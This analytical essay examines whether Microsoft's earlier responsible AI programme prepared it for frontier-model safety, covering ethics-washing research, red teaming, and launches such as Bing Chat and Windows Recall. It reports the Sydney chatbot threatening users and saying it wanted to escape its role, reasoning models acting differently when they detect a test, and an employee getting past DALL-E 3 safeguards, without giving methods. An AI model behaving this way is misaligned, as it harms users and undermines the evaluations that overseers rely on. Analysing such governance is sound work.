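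Critics of AI companies often make the harsher charge of ethics washing. The case study *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies the term to companies that treat ethics as a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint. Publishing principles is not in itself a sign of bad faith, but according to *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a paper on product managers, it becomes ethics washing when a company doesn't turn those principles into regular practice.

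Several studies have looked for this gap by talking to the people who do the work. Metcalf and colleagues combined ethnographic research with interviews of 17 people who handled ethics at large technology companies, as part of their job or as a personal mission. They found that companies were building their ethics procedures around the same commercial assumptions that had caused the problems, and warned that ethics could become "a performance of procedure rather than an enactment of responsible values". One engineer told them that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

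*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Most commonly, organisations acted only when journalists, regulators or other outsiders pushed them. Fourteen of the 26 practitioners worked on their projects alone, and 11 did so in their own time. Microsoft already had a central office and a review process by then, so it was ahead of most of these organisations. But one recommendation from a workshop on the findings was to let people at different levels veto a project, whereas Microsoft tells its Responsible AI Champions to inform decision-makers, not police them.

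Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing industry events. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics workers, but three things got in their way:

- Managers cared most about launching products on time.
- Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure.
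- Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on.

One former ethics worker said that when the team stood in the way of a launch, sometimes no vice president would support it. Another interviewee left a company partly because of the stress of being the person who would have to tell teams to stop.

On paper, Microsoft has much of what these interviewees wanted, including executives accountable for each division and an impact assessment before development begins. The studies still give reason to check whether people use that authority when a product is late.

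More recent work is mixed. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers' work with a technology organisation that wanted to improve its responsible AI procedures. The researchers sat in on 11 meetings and four working sessions in 2023, and also interviewed staff. They had expected to refine templates and checklists, but found that the more pressing problem was that staff felt disconnected from the process and resisted it. They advise caution in generalising from a single organisation.

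Deng and colleagues, more than half of whom work at Microsoft Research, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that responsible AI work used to depend on a few enthusiasts, but that many companies now have specialised staff and regular procedures, and some judge employees partly on the quality of their documentation. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

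That figure is less damning than it looks, because it counts studies from the whole period and can't show how common the problem is today. Most of the research relies on interviews, which can reveal obstacles but can't measure how often a review prevents harm. According to the literature review, which covers little research on generative AI, it is unclear whether the findings apply to the development of large general-purpose models.

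Deng and colleagues also warn about "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing its decisions. They cite research on American personnel departments after anti-discrimination laws were passed. Companies created new procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of good conduct even where little had changed. Governments that now require frontier safety frameworks could make the same mistake.

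A gap between policy and practice need not be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with insiders and outsiders. Companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. This is a fair defence of people's motives, but an accidental gap could be as dangerous as a deliberate one.

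A stronger defence is that formal procedures give employees something to appeal to. Ali and colleagues reject a simple ethics-washing explanation because the workers they met changed some products, though inconsistently and often through personal persuasion. Microsoft says the review of its radiology tool Smart Impression also changed that product. The company's silence about refusals may also hide some successes, since Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

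### The case for waiting

Someone could accept that the older programme was poor preparation and still think Microsoft started its frontier work at about the right time. Microsoft makes part of this case by calling the framework "targeted and proportional", meaning it should catch dangerous models in time "without imposing requirements on less capable models".

There are good reasons to wait. A biological weapons assessment takes specialists' time, and a small model that summarises meetings doesn't need one. Tests written too early may also target the wrong technology. The 2022 Standard was already hard to apply to agents a few years later, and a detailed set of catastrophic-risk rules from 2018 might have become just as hard to apply. People who fill in pointless forms also learn to fill in all forms without thinking, so needless requirements could even make decoupling worse.

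Proportionality is a good argument for testing weak models lightly, but a much worse one for delaying preparations. Waiting is safe only if the company can finish preparing between the first warning and the arrival of the danger. Suppose a benchmark gives six months' warning, but it takes 18 months to hire biologists, develop reliable tests and secure the model weights. The company would be a year late even if it started preparing on the day of the warning.

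Some of these preparations take years, as the unfinished Secure Future Initiative suggests. Early paperwork would not have completed that initiative or produced the missing thresholds for loss of control, but earlier research and hiring might have helped.

Microsoft could answer that starting late is safe because it has promised to pause, so the company would bear the consequences rather than the public. This is a good answer if the company keeps its promise, but a thief could still steal the weights during a pause. The less prepared Microsoft is, the longer the pause would have to last, and the more tempted executives would be to decide that weak safeguards were good enough.

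The best policy is probably to start early on whatever takes longest, such as security, hiring experts and research into tests, and to save the heavier reviews for models that need them. Microsoft's framework is compatible with this, but matching precautions to risk doesn't explain why a company that had been reviewing AI since 2017 still had so many of these preparations to make.

### The disputed facts

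Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer:

- **What did the frontier work inherit?** The older programme deserves more credit if its people, testing methods and lines of authority moved into the new work, and less if Microsoft had to hire new specialists and invent new procedures.
- **Did the older process hold under pressure?** Cases in which reviewers delayed or stopped a valuable product would count against the charge of display. Cases in which executives launched one despite serious warnings would support it.
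- **Does Microsoft apply the framework to its own models?** Published ratings and detailed test results would be evidence that the policy has reached practice, though not that the tests are good enough.
- **What caused the framework?** It might have come from Microsoft's earlier experience, the Seoul pledge, new laws or more capable models. If companies without a long history of AI governance wrote similar frameworks at about the same time, early process was probably not necessary for writing one, though it might still help a company to carry it out.

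## What carried over from the older programme

The older programme contributed more administration than technical skill to Microsoft's frontier work. Many of the same people maintain the rules and approve releases. The skill needed to test models for catastrophic risk came partly from Microsoft's security staff and researchers, and the rest from OpenAI and outside specialists. Almost all the evidence for this comes from Microsoft's own account.

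The table below compares the two systems. A part is labelled inherited if the same people or procedures now do the same job for frontier models, adapted if Microsoft changed an existing practice, and new if the older programme had no close equivalent. Similarity doesn't prove that a practice came from the older programme, since two teams can reach the same idea separately or copy it from the same outside source. Quotations are from the February 2026 framework unless the table names another source. Several entries also draw on a description of its safety policies that Microsoft (2023) prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, more than a year before the framework.

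| Part | Older programme | Frontier framework | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Someone proposes a use that could cause serious harm | Frontier-model laws cover the model, or Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned it | Adapted | By 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed capability thresholds that triggered a joint review |
| What reviewers examine | A product, its users and its setting | A model's abilities, before and after safeguards | Adapted | In 2024 reviewers of Copilot's voice feature had the underlying model tested too |
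| Risk modelling | Threat models for software and scientific AI | A risk model for each tracked capability | Adapted | Microsoft's 2025 report describes reviews that developed "a detailed threat model" |
| How they judge severity | Three criteria for special review, then conditions to suit the case | Four risk levels with written thresholds | New | The thresholds fill an appendix of their own |
| Elicitation | Testers mainly look for unsafe behaviour | Testers try to get the model's best performance | New | "concerted efforts at capability elicitation" |
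| Protection of weights | General company security rules | Stronger security for higher-risk models | New to the programme | The framework cites security standards, and the 2022 Standard left security to other policies |
| Who tests | Product teams, or the AI Red Team for high-risk products | Internal specialists, sometimes with outside experts | Adapted | Microsoft was still building outside testing capacity for its own frontier models in 2023 |
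| Who decides | Reviewers, with senior executives for the hardest cases | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Inherited | "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program" |
| Release of low- and medium-risk models | Ordinary programme rules | The same rules | Inherited | "in line with Responsible AI Program requirements" |
| Changes to the rules | Office of Responsible AI | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews them | Inherited | Natasha Crampton leads the office and holds this post |
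| What outsiders see | Product documentation and annual totals | Also a model's risk rating and a summary of its tests | Adapted | The documentation must still cover older concerns such as bias |
| What follows release | Monitoring, user reports and incident response | The same, plus a new screen at least every six months | Mostly inherited | "abuse monitoring in line with Microsoft's Product Terms" |

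### The inherited administration

The framework lets Microsoft release low- and medium-risk models under the ordinary rules, so it depends heavily on the older programme. These models include those with a medium weapons rating, which can give an expert some help with a known weapon. If customers find a way around such a model's refusals, Microsoft has to rely on the older programme's monitoring and incident response.

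Microsoft doesn't name the executives who approve frontier releases, but its description fits Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, who lead the Responsible AI Council. Under the older system, staff took only new and high-impact cases to top executives, whereas the framework sends the results of deeper assessments to these executives or their delegates. Leaders who have spent years on sensitive cases should be good at questioning a project team, but that experience won't help them judge whether a biology test was hard enough.

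Crampton, once Aether's chief counsel, also provides continuity. In its 2025 transparency report, Microsoft lists the framework among its new policies for developing models and says that her office leads the writing of such policies, so her staff probably led the drafting of the framework.

Microsoft fitted the 2026 Standard to the framework, so engineers can meet the framework's requirements for a frontier model through a familiar process. In 2025 Microsoft was also connecting its central responsible AI software to its model training systems to record training details automatically. It did this to comply with transparency rules, but the records could also help staff notice when a model needs screening.

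Incident response may be the most practised part of what carried over. For about two decades, Microsoft's security process has included a stage for handling unexpected problems after release, and the company now uses the same methods for AI. Microsoft reports that every serious AI incident in 2024 involved people deliberately misusing its products or trying to get around their protections. Investigating such cases gives staff experience with determined attackers, which is relevant to several of the dangers the framework tracks.

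In 2025 over 600 submissions to the Microsoft Security Response Center became full AI safety or security cases, and Microsoft says chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were among the most frequent subjects. Microsoft classed 28 percent of the cases as "not a vulnerability", and a chatbot's answer about nerve agents may contain nothing beyond a school textbook, so these reports don't mean that anyone came close to building a weapon. The older programme can collect such reports and send them to the right team, but someone on that team needs to know enough chemistry to judge whether an alarming answer is dangerous.

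### Practice on OpenAI's models

Microsoft gained much of its early experience with powerful models by reviewing OpenAI's. In 2021 the two companies set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. They set capability levels that would trigger a review, and the reviewers' job included finding out what a model could do. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

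The board is a closer forerunner of the framework than the Sensitive Uses review, because the board's reviews started from a model's abilities. It also began about three years before the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft writes that the companies created it "well ahead of regulation or external commitments" that would have required one. This early start is good evidence of foresight, although the document does not include the thresholds, and Microsoft does not say there whether the board examined weapons risks.

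Staff drew on both companies to prepare the board's files. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard provided a method for recording and managing risks, and OpenAI's experience of building and deploying advanced models provided much of the knowledge of how frontier models behave. Microsoft also held its own safety review afterwards, but that review examined the model as part of a finished product.

Microsoft's staff did test some models themselves. According to Crampton, quoted by Chambers in the trade magazine Technology Record, Microsoft received a new OpenAI model in the summer of 2022 and quickly gathered testers to probe the "raw model" before engineers had built a product around it. Crampton said the results helped Microsoft plan safeguards for combining the model with web search, and helped OpenAI make the model itself safer. The model was probably GPT-4, which later powered Microsoft's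 Bing Chat.

Aether examined GPT-4 in a Laser study. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the experts who conduct these studies look at what a technology needs in the short term and also recommend longer-term research and new processes. They have identified possible harmful behaviour in the technologies they examined and proposed continuing reviews.

Some of this technical work by the older programme's own experts may also have helped the company prepare for catastrophic risk, even if nobody intended that. For example, a team that measures how well a programming assistant finds and fixes faults also learns something about how well it might help a hacker find them. But the account gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the experts measured such abilities.

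By 2024 the Sensitive Uses team was organising similar tests. Before Microsoft released a voice feature for Copilot, internal and external testers attacked both the product and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model inside it. They tested with and without extra safeguards, much as the framework requires a rating before and after protections are added. One of their main concerns was that the system might imitate a real person's voice. The same method works well for catastrophic risks, but testing for those requires different subject knowledge.

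### The Emerging Technologies programme

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says it launched the Emerging Technologies programme, which studies new AI abilities, in 2025. But a year earlier, Microsoft had described a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team that drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and AI agents during 2024. The 2025 launch therefore seems to have formalised work that began before the framework appeared.

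The team looks for new problems in Sensitive Uses cases and talks to researchers and product planners. It then gives engineers early advice, which can later become formal policy. This work is good preparation for the framework's own search for new dangers.

The team's work on AI agents is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. An agent that controls a computer and keeps its memory between sessions can do more without supervision, and a mistake or hidden instruction from one day can affect what it does the next. The skills engineers gain by learning to limit an agent's access and shut it down reliably could also help with loss of control. None of the topics Microsoft names for the team concerns weapons.

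### The AI Red Team

Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for security weaknesses in AI systems. The team later began testing for responsible AI problems too, such as harmful answers to people who weren't trying to misuse a product. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the team is independent of the product teams and manually tests models and products the company considers high-risk. Developers generally do this testing themselves for less risky products.

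The team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. The 2024 operations covered every flagship model that Microsoft added to the Azure OpenAI Service, so the team was used to attacking models as well as finished products by the time Microsoft published the framework. The totals do not separate out operations that concerned catastrophic risks, and one operation could be much larger than another.

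The team's skills were best suited to assessing the risk of cyberattacks. An experienced security tester can judge whether a model has written a working attack, and can often run the attack safely on a test network. In 2024 the team began using two outside tools, InspectAI and Vivaria, in cybersecurity exercises. Over the next year or so, Microsoft's central teams also paid particular attention to measuring offensive cyber abilities.

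Biological weapons risks are much harder for such a team to assess. A tester might trick a model into giving instructions for growing a pathogen, but a biologist would have to judge whether the instructions would work, and nobody could safely find out by following them. Microsoft's 2024 description of its Phi-3 tests listed phishing and cybersecurity, hate speech, sexual content and violence. The list ended with "and more", so the team may also have tested for weapons knowledge.

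The Red Team also makes it harder to decide how much credit the Responsible AI programme deserves. Microsoft counts the team as part of its responsible AI community, but the team began with security problems and used methods Microsoft's security staff already knew. A company with good security engineers and no AI ethics committee might have built something similar.

### What Microsoft had to add

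The framework's four risk levels depart further from the older programme than its administration does. The older Sensitive Uses criteria don't rank projects on a common scale. Microsoft's nearest older equivalent is its AI "bug bar", which assigns severity levels to security flaws and harmful content. Engineers can usually fix a flaw without making the product less useful, but a model may be dangerous because of an ability that customers want.

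Elicitation, which means finding the most that a model can do, differs from most red teaming. A red team can report a problem as soon as it makes a model misbehave once, but testers doing elicitation have to keep improving their methods. This takes people who know how to train large models, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited the company's experience of training them.

The older programme contributed more to risk modelling. In 2024 Sensitive Uses reviewers received more cases involving AI for scientific research than in previous years. Microsoft's MatterGen research tool, for example, proposes new materials that might be useful in products such as batteries and magnets. Because such discoveries have many possible applications, reviewers of scientific AI typically worked out how someone might misuse a tool and designed safeguards to match.

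In such a review of a tool that designs new chemicals, the reviewers might ask who would want a toxic compound, whether the tool could design one, and whether that person could get the ingredients and make it. If making the compound were the hardest step, they might restrict the tool's advice on production more tightly than its advice on general chemistry. The framework's risk models use the same reasoning about attackers and bottlenecks.

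These cases are some of the best evidence for the maturation argument, because staff using criteria from 2017 had arrived at a method suited to catastrophic risk. They don't show a long head start, though, because the increase came in 2024, the year Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments.

Microsoft's researchers also had useful experience in measurement. In 2024 the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a group within Microsoft Research, proposed using social science methods to check whether AI tests measure what their designers intend. Assessors need much the same skill under the frontier safety framework, which requires them to record their assumptions and any doubts about a test's validity.

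Another group, the AI Frontiers lab, responded to benchmarks becoming too easy by publishing a collection that was still difficult for leading models, and used it to compare 12 of them. The framework's 70 percent rule for benchmarks addresses the same problem. Microsoft does not credit either research group in the framework, so they may not have influenced it, but the company clearly had people who understood these problems.

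Their expertise is an exception to the general pattern because it is technical and came from inside Microsoft, but it has limits. Microsoft's researchers found that some reasoning models behaved differently when they detected a test, and were more likely to help with harmful requests that seemed hypothetical. An assessor who knows this can design a better test, but still needs a specialist to judge whether the model's help would be dangerous.

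The older programme contributed little to protecting model weights. For this part of the framework, Microsoft relies on established computer security standards and uses security levels from the research organisation RAND as a benchmark. The company's security staff know far more about this than its AI ethics reviewers. Microsoft therefore started with decades of security experience, but also with the weaknesses that the Cyber Safety Review Board had criticised less than a year earlier.

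### Outside testers and governments

Microsoft arranged much of its outside help with catastrophic risk after 2022. In July 2023, Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to work with the White House on standards for evaluating large-scale risks (Microsoft, 2023). That October, Microsoft told the British government it was still building the capacity to organise outside tests of highly capable models that it might train itself. The tests were to cover dangerous abilities, including those related to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

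This was at least six years after Aether began. The delay is partly understandable, because Microsoft wasn't yet training models at the frontier and could rely on OpenAI to test OpenAI's models. But the delay shows that the older programme had not produced a complete system for testing Microsoft's models for catastrophic risk.

The company had more help by 2026. In the year covered by its latest transparency report, it worked with ten firms specialising in general AI risks and red teaming, as well as the eight firms and government institutes with expertise in high-severity risks. An endnote to the figure of eight cites the Frontier Governance Framework, which suggests that at least some of the work on high-severity risks was connected to the framework. Microsoft does not name the eight or say what each did.

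Microsoft also has a memorandum of understanding with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a collaboration agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. It announced both in May 2026, 15 months after publishing the first framework. Under these agreements, experts with national security backgrounds can help examine Microsoft's models and try to get past their safeguards.

Much of the joint research concerns attacks on AI systems. Microsoft and the American centre are studying jailbreaks, hidden instructions and whether systems follow safety rules in high-stakes situations. Microsoft's research with the British institute includes the cybersecurity and reliability of AI agents. The AI Red Team already works on some of these subjects, so Microsoft's staff should be able to contribute as well as learn.

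A company can be well prepared and still rely on outsiders. Governments keep some knowledge about weapons secret, and a company can't get it just by hiring people. Outside testers may also be less inclined to overlook a problem in a product that Microsoft wants to sell. Microsoft's earlier experience of bringing external testers into product reviews and using their findings helps here.

Microsoft still needs some specialist knowledge of its own, because the internal experts who decide whether to seek outside help must also judge the results. If they know little about biology, they might not recognise a worrying answer or realise that an outside laboratory had tested the wrong thing. Microsoft does not say in the framework which subjects these experts know.

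### Who does the frontier work?

The professional backgrounds listed for the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team in Microsoft's 2025 transparency report include engineering, cybersecurity, public policy, international relations, social science and law, but not biology, chemistry or nuclear science. Microsoft doesn't list those three sciences among the specialisms of the wider Sensitive Uses Panel either. Both groups are well suited to the older programme's reviews and to some questions about manipulation or cyberattacks.

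Microsoft says the experts behind its scientific research elsewhere in the company include molecular biologists and computational chemists. They could help assess frontier models or advise on which outside specialists to hire, but the report does not say that they do. Designing a better battery also takes different knowledge from working out how someone might make a weapon.

University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026), a profile of one staff member, supports the view that organisational skills carried over. Steph Ballard, a director of responsible AI practice at Microsoft, helps write baseline security requirements for teams building AI, and studies regulation and frontier risks such as biological weapons and cyberwarfare.

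Ballard trained in value sensitive design, which means considering human values from the start of a technology's development. She says this taught her to "translate between technology and policy" and find agreement among people with different priorities. Frontier work needs this skill, since a biologist's warning is useless if engineers and executives don't understand it. But one person's career can't show where most of the staff came from.

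Microsoft's 2026 transparency report gives no headcount for frontier work, and its staff figures for 2023 cover the whole programme and predate the framework. Total headcount also doesn't show whether experienced people have left. In 2023 Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team, which had worked with software developers on early AI products, and then said it wanted to hire more people for responsible AI (Redmond Channel Partner, 2023). New employees could fill the gap in staffing but still lack the old team's knowledge of the company.

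On balance, the published record suggests that much of the older programme's administrative process carried over. So did substantial technical knowledge about cyberattacks, but much less about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which is roughly what Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts. Loss of control falls somewhere in between, because Microsoft has useful experience with limiting and monitoring agents but still has no agreed way to rate the danger.

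The most useful missing evidence is the previous jobs and expertise of the people who carry out deeper assessments. If many came from Aether, the Sensitive Uses team or the AI Red Team, the older programme would deserve more technical credit than the public documents can support. If Microsoft hired most of them after 2023, the older programme would have contributed mainly a place for them to work and a route to the executives. It would also help to see an early draft of the framework, the Deployment Safety Board's thresholds, and an example of an older precedent changing how assessors tested a frontier model.

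## Whether the process held under commercial pressure

Experienced reviewers and a route to senior executives are useful only if the executives listen when a product is about to launch. Microsoft's record is mixed. It has turned away individual customers and withdrawn weak features on its own initiative. For its most important products, pressure to change course has usually come from journalists, security researchers or an employee who went public. There is no well-documented case in which Microsoft's reviewers alone delayed a flagship launch.

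Much of the evidence comes from journalists and former employees, which makes it more independent than Microsoft's own reports, but Microsoft is the only source for most of the refusals.

### Customers and features Microsoft turned down

In April 2019 Brad Smith told a conference at Stanford University that Microsoft had rejected a Californian law enforcement agency's request for face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The agency planned to compare everyone it pulled over with a database of suspects. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2019), Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and members of minorities more often than other people, because the system had been trained mostly on pictures of white people and men.

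Smith said Microsoft had also declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a nonprofit that rates political rights, classed as not free. Microsoft did agree to supply an American prison, a limited setting where it expected the technology to improve safety.

Aether's Sensitive Uses review already covered projects that could restrict human rights. The police request closely resembles the traffic-stop case on Microsoft's training page, so the review probably worked as intended. Microsoft identified the problem before the system could harm anyone, although outside research had already shown that such systems made more mistakes with women and minorities. The company wouldn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check its account or tell how much revenue it gave up.

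Microsoft took longer to adopt a general rule. In December 2018 it did not rule out sales to police. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over police violence, Smith said the company would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law governing it. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* that two competitors had already made similar announcements. Smith also said Microsoft was not selling the technology to American police departments at the time, so the company gave up little immediate business by making the promise.

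Microsoft's synthetic voice service, Custom Neural Voice, is a better example of a product that changed because of a review. It can imitate a particular person's speech, which is useful for audiobooks or for people who are losing their voice, but also for fraud. In 2022 Natasha Crampton wrote that a Sensitive Uses review had led Microsoft to restrict the service. Customers must apply for access and keep to approved uses, and the speaker must take part in creating the voice, which includes recording a statement of consent. The reviewers anticipated the risk of misuse, and Microsoft accepted a smaller market for the product.

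In June 2022, with the publication of its second Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft announced that it would retire tools meant to infer a person's emotions, age or gender from a photograph of their face. Crampton said experts inside and outside the company had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and whether software could infer them reliably across different groups of people. The Standard requires teams to show that a product works for its intended uses, which they arguably could not do for emotion inference. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using the tools. Microsoft kept some of the technology for Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

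Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition even though customers were already using it. But it was a small part of the company's cloud business, and academics had criticised such tools for years.

A more recent case involved Grok 4, a frontier model from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI released it in July 2025, days after an earlier version of its chatbot had posted praise of Hitler. Microsoft had been preparing to offer Grok 4 on Azure. According to the technology site TechStory, Microsoft's security teams spent July attacking the model and found serious problems, so the company held back the public release on Azure. Microsoft made Grok 4 available there that September.

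If the report is accurate, Microsoft's testing delayed a powerful model, as the frontier framework would sometimes require. But Microsoft already knew from the scandal what to look for, and the delay mainly affected another company's product. Microsoft could keep selling OpenAI's models in the meantime.

### Bing's chatbot

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. It was the company's most important consumer launch in years and a chance to take business from Google. Microsoft later confirmed, as GeekWire reported, that the chatbot had run on an early version of GPT-4 from the start.

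The process for such a product was demanding on paper. Microsoft says that before the preview its staff worked with OpenAI to attack the underlying model, then tested the chatbot itself in a similar way over many rounds. Other testers looked for problems that might arise in innocent use. The company released the chatbot to a limited group first so that it could deal with problems before more people had access.

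The problems appeared within days. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist for the New York Times, the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape its role as a search engine, declared its love for Roose, and claimed he was unhappily married (Fortune (2023)). It insulted and threatened other users. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 exchanges a day, because the chatbot often behaved strangely in long sessions. Microsoft relaxed the limits over the following weeks.

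Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reasonable defence of testing a product with a small public audience, but it is much weaker here because Microsoft had already tested a similar chatbot on the public in India. By late November 2022, more than two months before the launch, some of those users were describing similar behaviour on Microsoft's support forum, according to Futurism's *Beta Busted*. When one user, Gupta, suggested sharing screenshots of an exchange, the chatbot replied, "You are either delusional or paranoid" (Fortune).

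The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of building an unfinished version of GPT-4 into Bing. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* adds that OpenAI mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. The warning doesn't prove that Microsoft ignored the danger, since it may have decided that a limited preview was a sufficient precaution.

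This may even have been an acceptable decision for a chatbot that insulted people, because the harm was limited and Microsoft reduced it in ten days with a simple change. But a correction after release would come too late for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### The test in India and the Deployment Safety Board

A more serious failure in the India trials later came to light. In 2022 Microsoft showed users there output from an early version of GPT-4 without first getting approval from the Deployment Safety Board, its joint review body with OpenAI.

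Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in June 2024. He had heard that the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users (Roose, 2024). By this account, the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied the story. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. After the article appeared, Shaw corrected his statement. He said Microsoft had found, "after more research", that Bing ran a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

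Microsoft therefore confirmed the most important part of the allegation. Shaw's published statement does not address whether the board could have stopped the wider release but chose not to, and Kokotajlo had only second-hand knowledge of that.

NZ Herald carried the original article, in which Shaw's false denial stands uncorrected. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* cited the denial while telling readers not to expect dramatic revelations from the former employees. In February 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models", but did not mention GPT-4.

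Shaw may have been repeating what colleagues believed. If so, Microsoft lacked a reliable record of which model its users had been talking to. A review that depends on a model's capabilities can't work unless the company knows where each model is running. Microsoft has since built inventories of its AI models and services, which should make the same mistake less likely.

The board's powers were never very clear to outsiders. Shaw's references to approval suggest that a model was supposed to have the board's consent. But in its 2023 description of the process, Microsoft did not say who sat on the board, whether one company's members could block the other's release, or what would happen if someone went ahead without permission. In the one known case where someone did, the board gave its approval afterwards. Kokotajlo said the board and OpenAI's other safety procedures rarely seemed to slow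 anything down.

The board's starting date is uncertain. Microsoft dates its processes to 2021, but Shaw said a predecessor to the board approved the first GPT-4 product. The companies may have had a working procedure for some time before they set up the formal board.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment in India as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman, its chief executive, for a few days in November 2023. In a deposition for the same lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). It isn't certain that Murati meant the joint board, but any such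 board can review only the models that executives send to it.

Musk lost the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the lawsuit was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the verdict did not settle whether its safety reviews had been adequate.

Neither company seems to have announced what became of the board. The overview of pre-release reviews in Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes the company's own generative AI reviews, the Sensitive Uses review and the Emerging Technologies programme, but no joint board with OpenAI. The board would have less influence now that the partnership is looser. It may have ended, or it may still meet without either company saying so.

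### The ethics and society team

In March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft laid off the whole ethics and society team in its AI division as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* broke the story. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, but Microsoft had moved most of them to other parts of the company before the layoffs.

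*AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023) summarises Platformer's account, which came from current and former employees. In that account, Nadella and Scott were pressing staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, and Microsoft cut the team so that it could move faster. In a statement quoted in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing" work and said its overall investment in responsible AI was increasing.

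Microsoft's reply was partly right. The Office of Responsible AI still existed, and by Microsoft's count, hundreds of people were working on responsible AI that August. Nothing in the public record suggests that the layoffs ended a required review or cancelled a rule.

But we can't tell from total headcount whether other employees took over the team's work. One former member told Platformer that engineers would read the office's principles and say they didn't know how the principles applied. "Our job was to show them", the employee said, and to write rules where none existed (Windows Central's *Backlash erupts as Microsoft cuts AI ethics staff*). Champions could do some of this, but most had other jobs and would have had less time for it.

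The timing of the dismissals also weakens the argument that experience accumulates. Microsoft dismissed people who had spent years translating its principles into product design just after the behaviour of Bing's chatbot made clear how little the company understood its newest products. Those who had moved elsewhere at Microsoft could still use their experience, but they no longer worked as a team with the time and standing to question a launch.

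Microsoft emphasises training in its latest report. It says more than 4,000 people attended responsible AI sessions in its data science programme in the first part of 2026, and that it has invested more in the staff who build custom systems for customers. Training spreads knowledge of the rules, but it doesn't give anyone more authority to object.

### Copilot Designer and Windows Recall

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing the company's image generators in his spare time when he found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind them. He reported it inside the company in December 2023, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he published an open letter about the problem on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down, according to Jones.

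In March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. CNBC reported that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, had produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to harmless requests. Jones said he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and change its age rating.

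Microsoft replied that it had established channels for employees to report concerns. It left the product available, but within days of CNBC's report blocked some of the prompts Jones had used. The company may have been right that the product didn't need to come off the market, but the speed of the change suggests that it could have acted on his reports earlier.

Windows Recall is a more encouraging case in one respect, because Microsoft delayed an important product. Recall takes frequent screenshots of what a person does on a computer so that AI can help them find something they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 as a main feature of new laptops due on sale on 18 June. Weeks earlier, Nadella had told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

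Security researchers who examined a test version found that Recall stored the text from these screenshots in a database that malicious software could easily copy. On 7 June Microsoft said it would switch Recall off by default, encrypt the database and require users to prove their identity before opening it. Six days later it postponed the release, and Recall did not reach ordinary users until April 2025.

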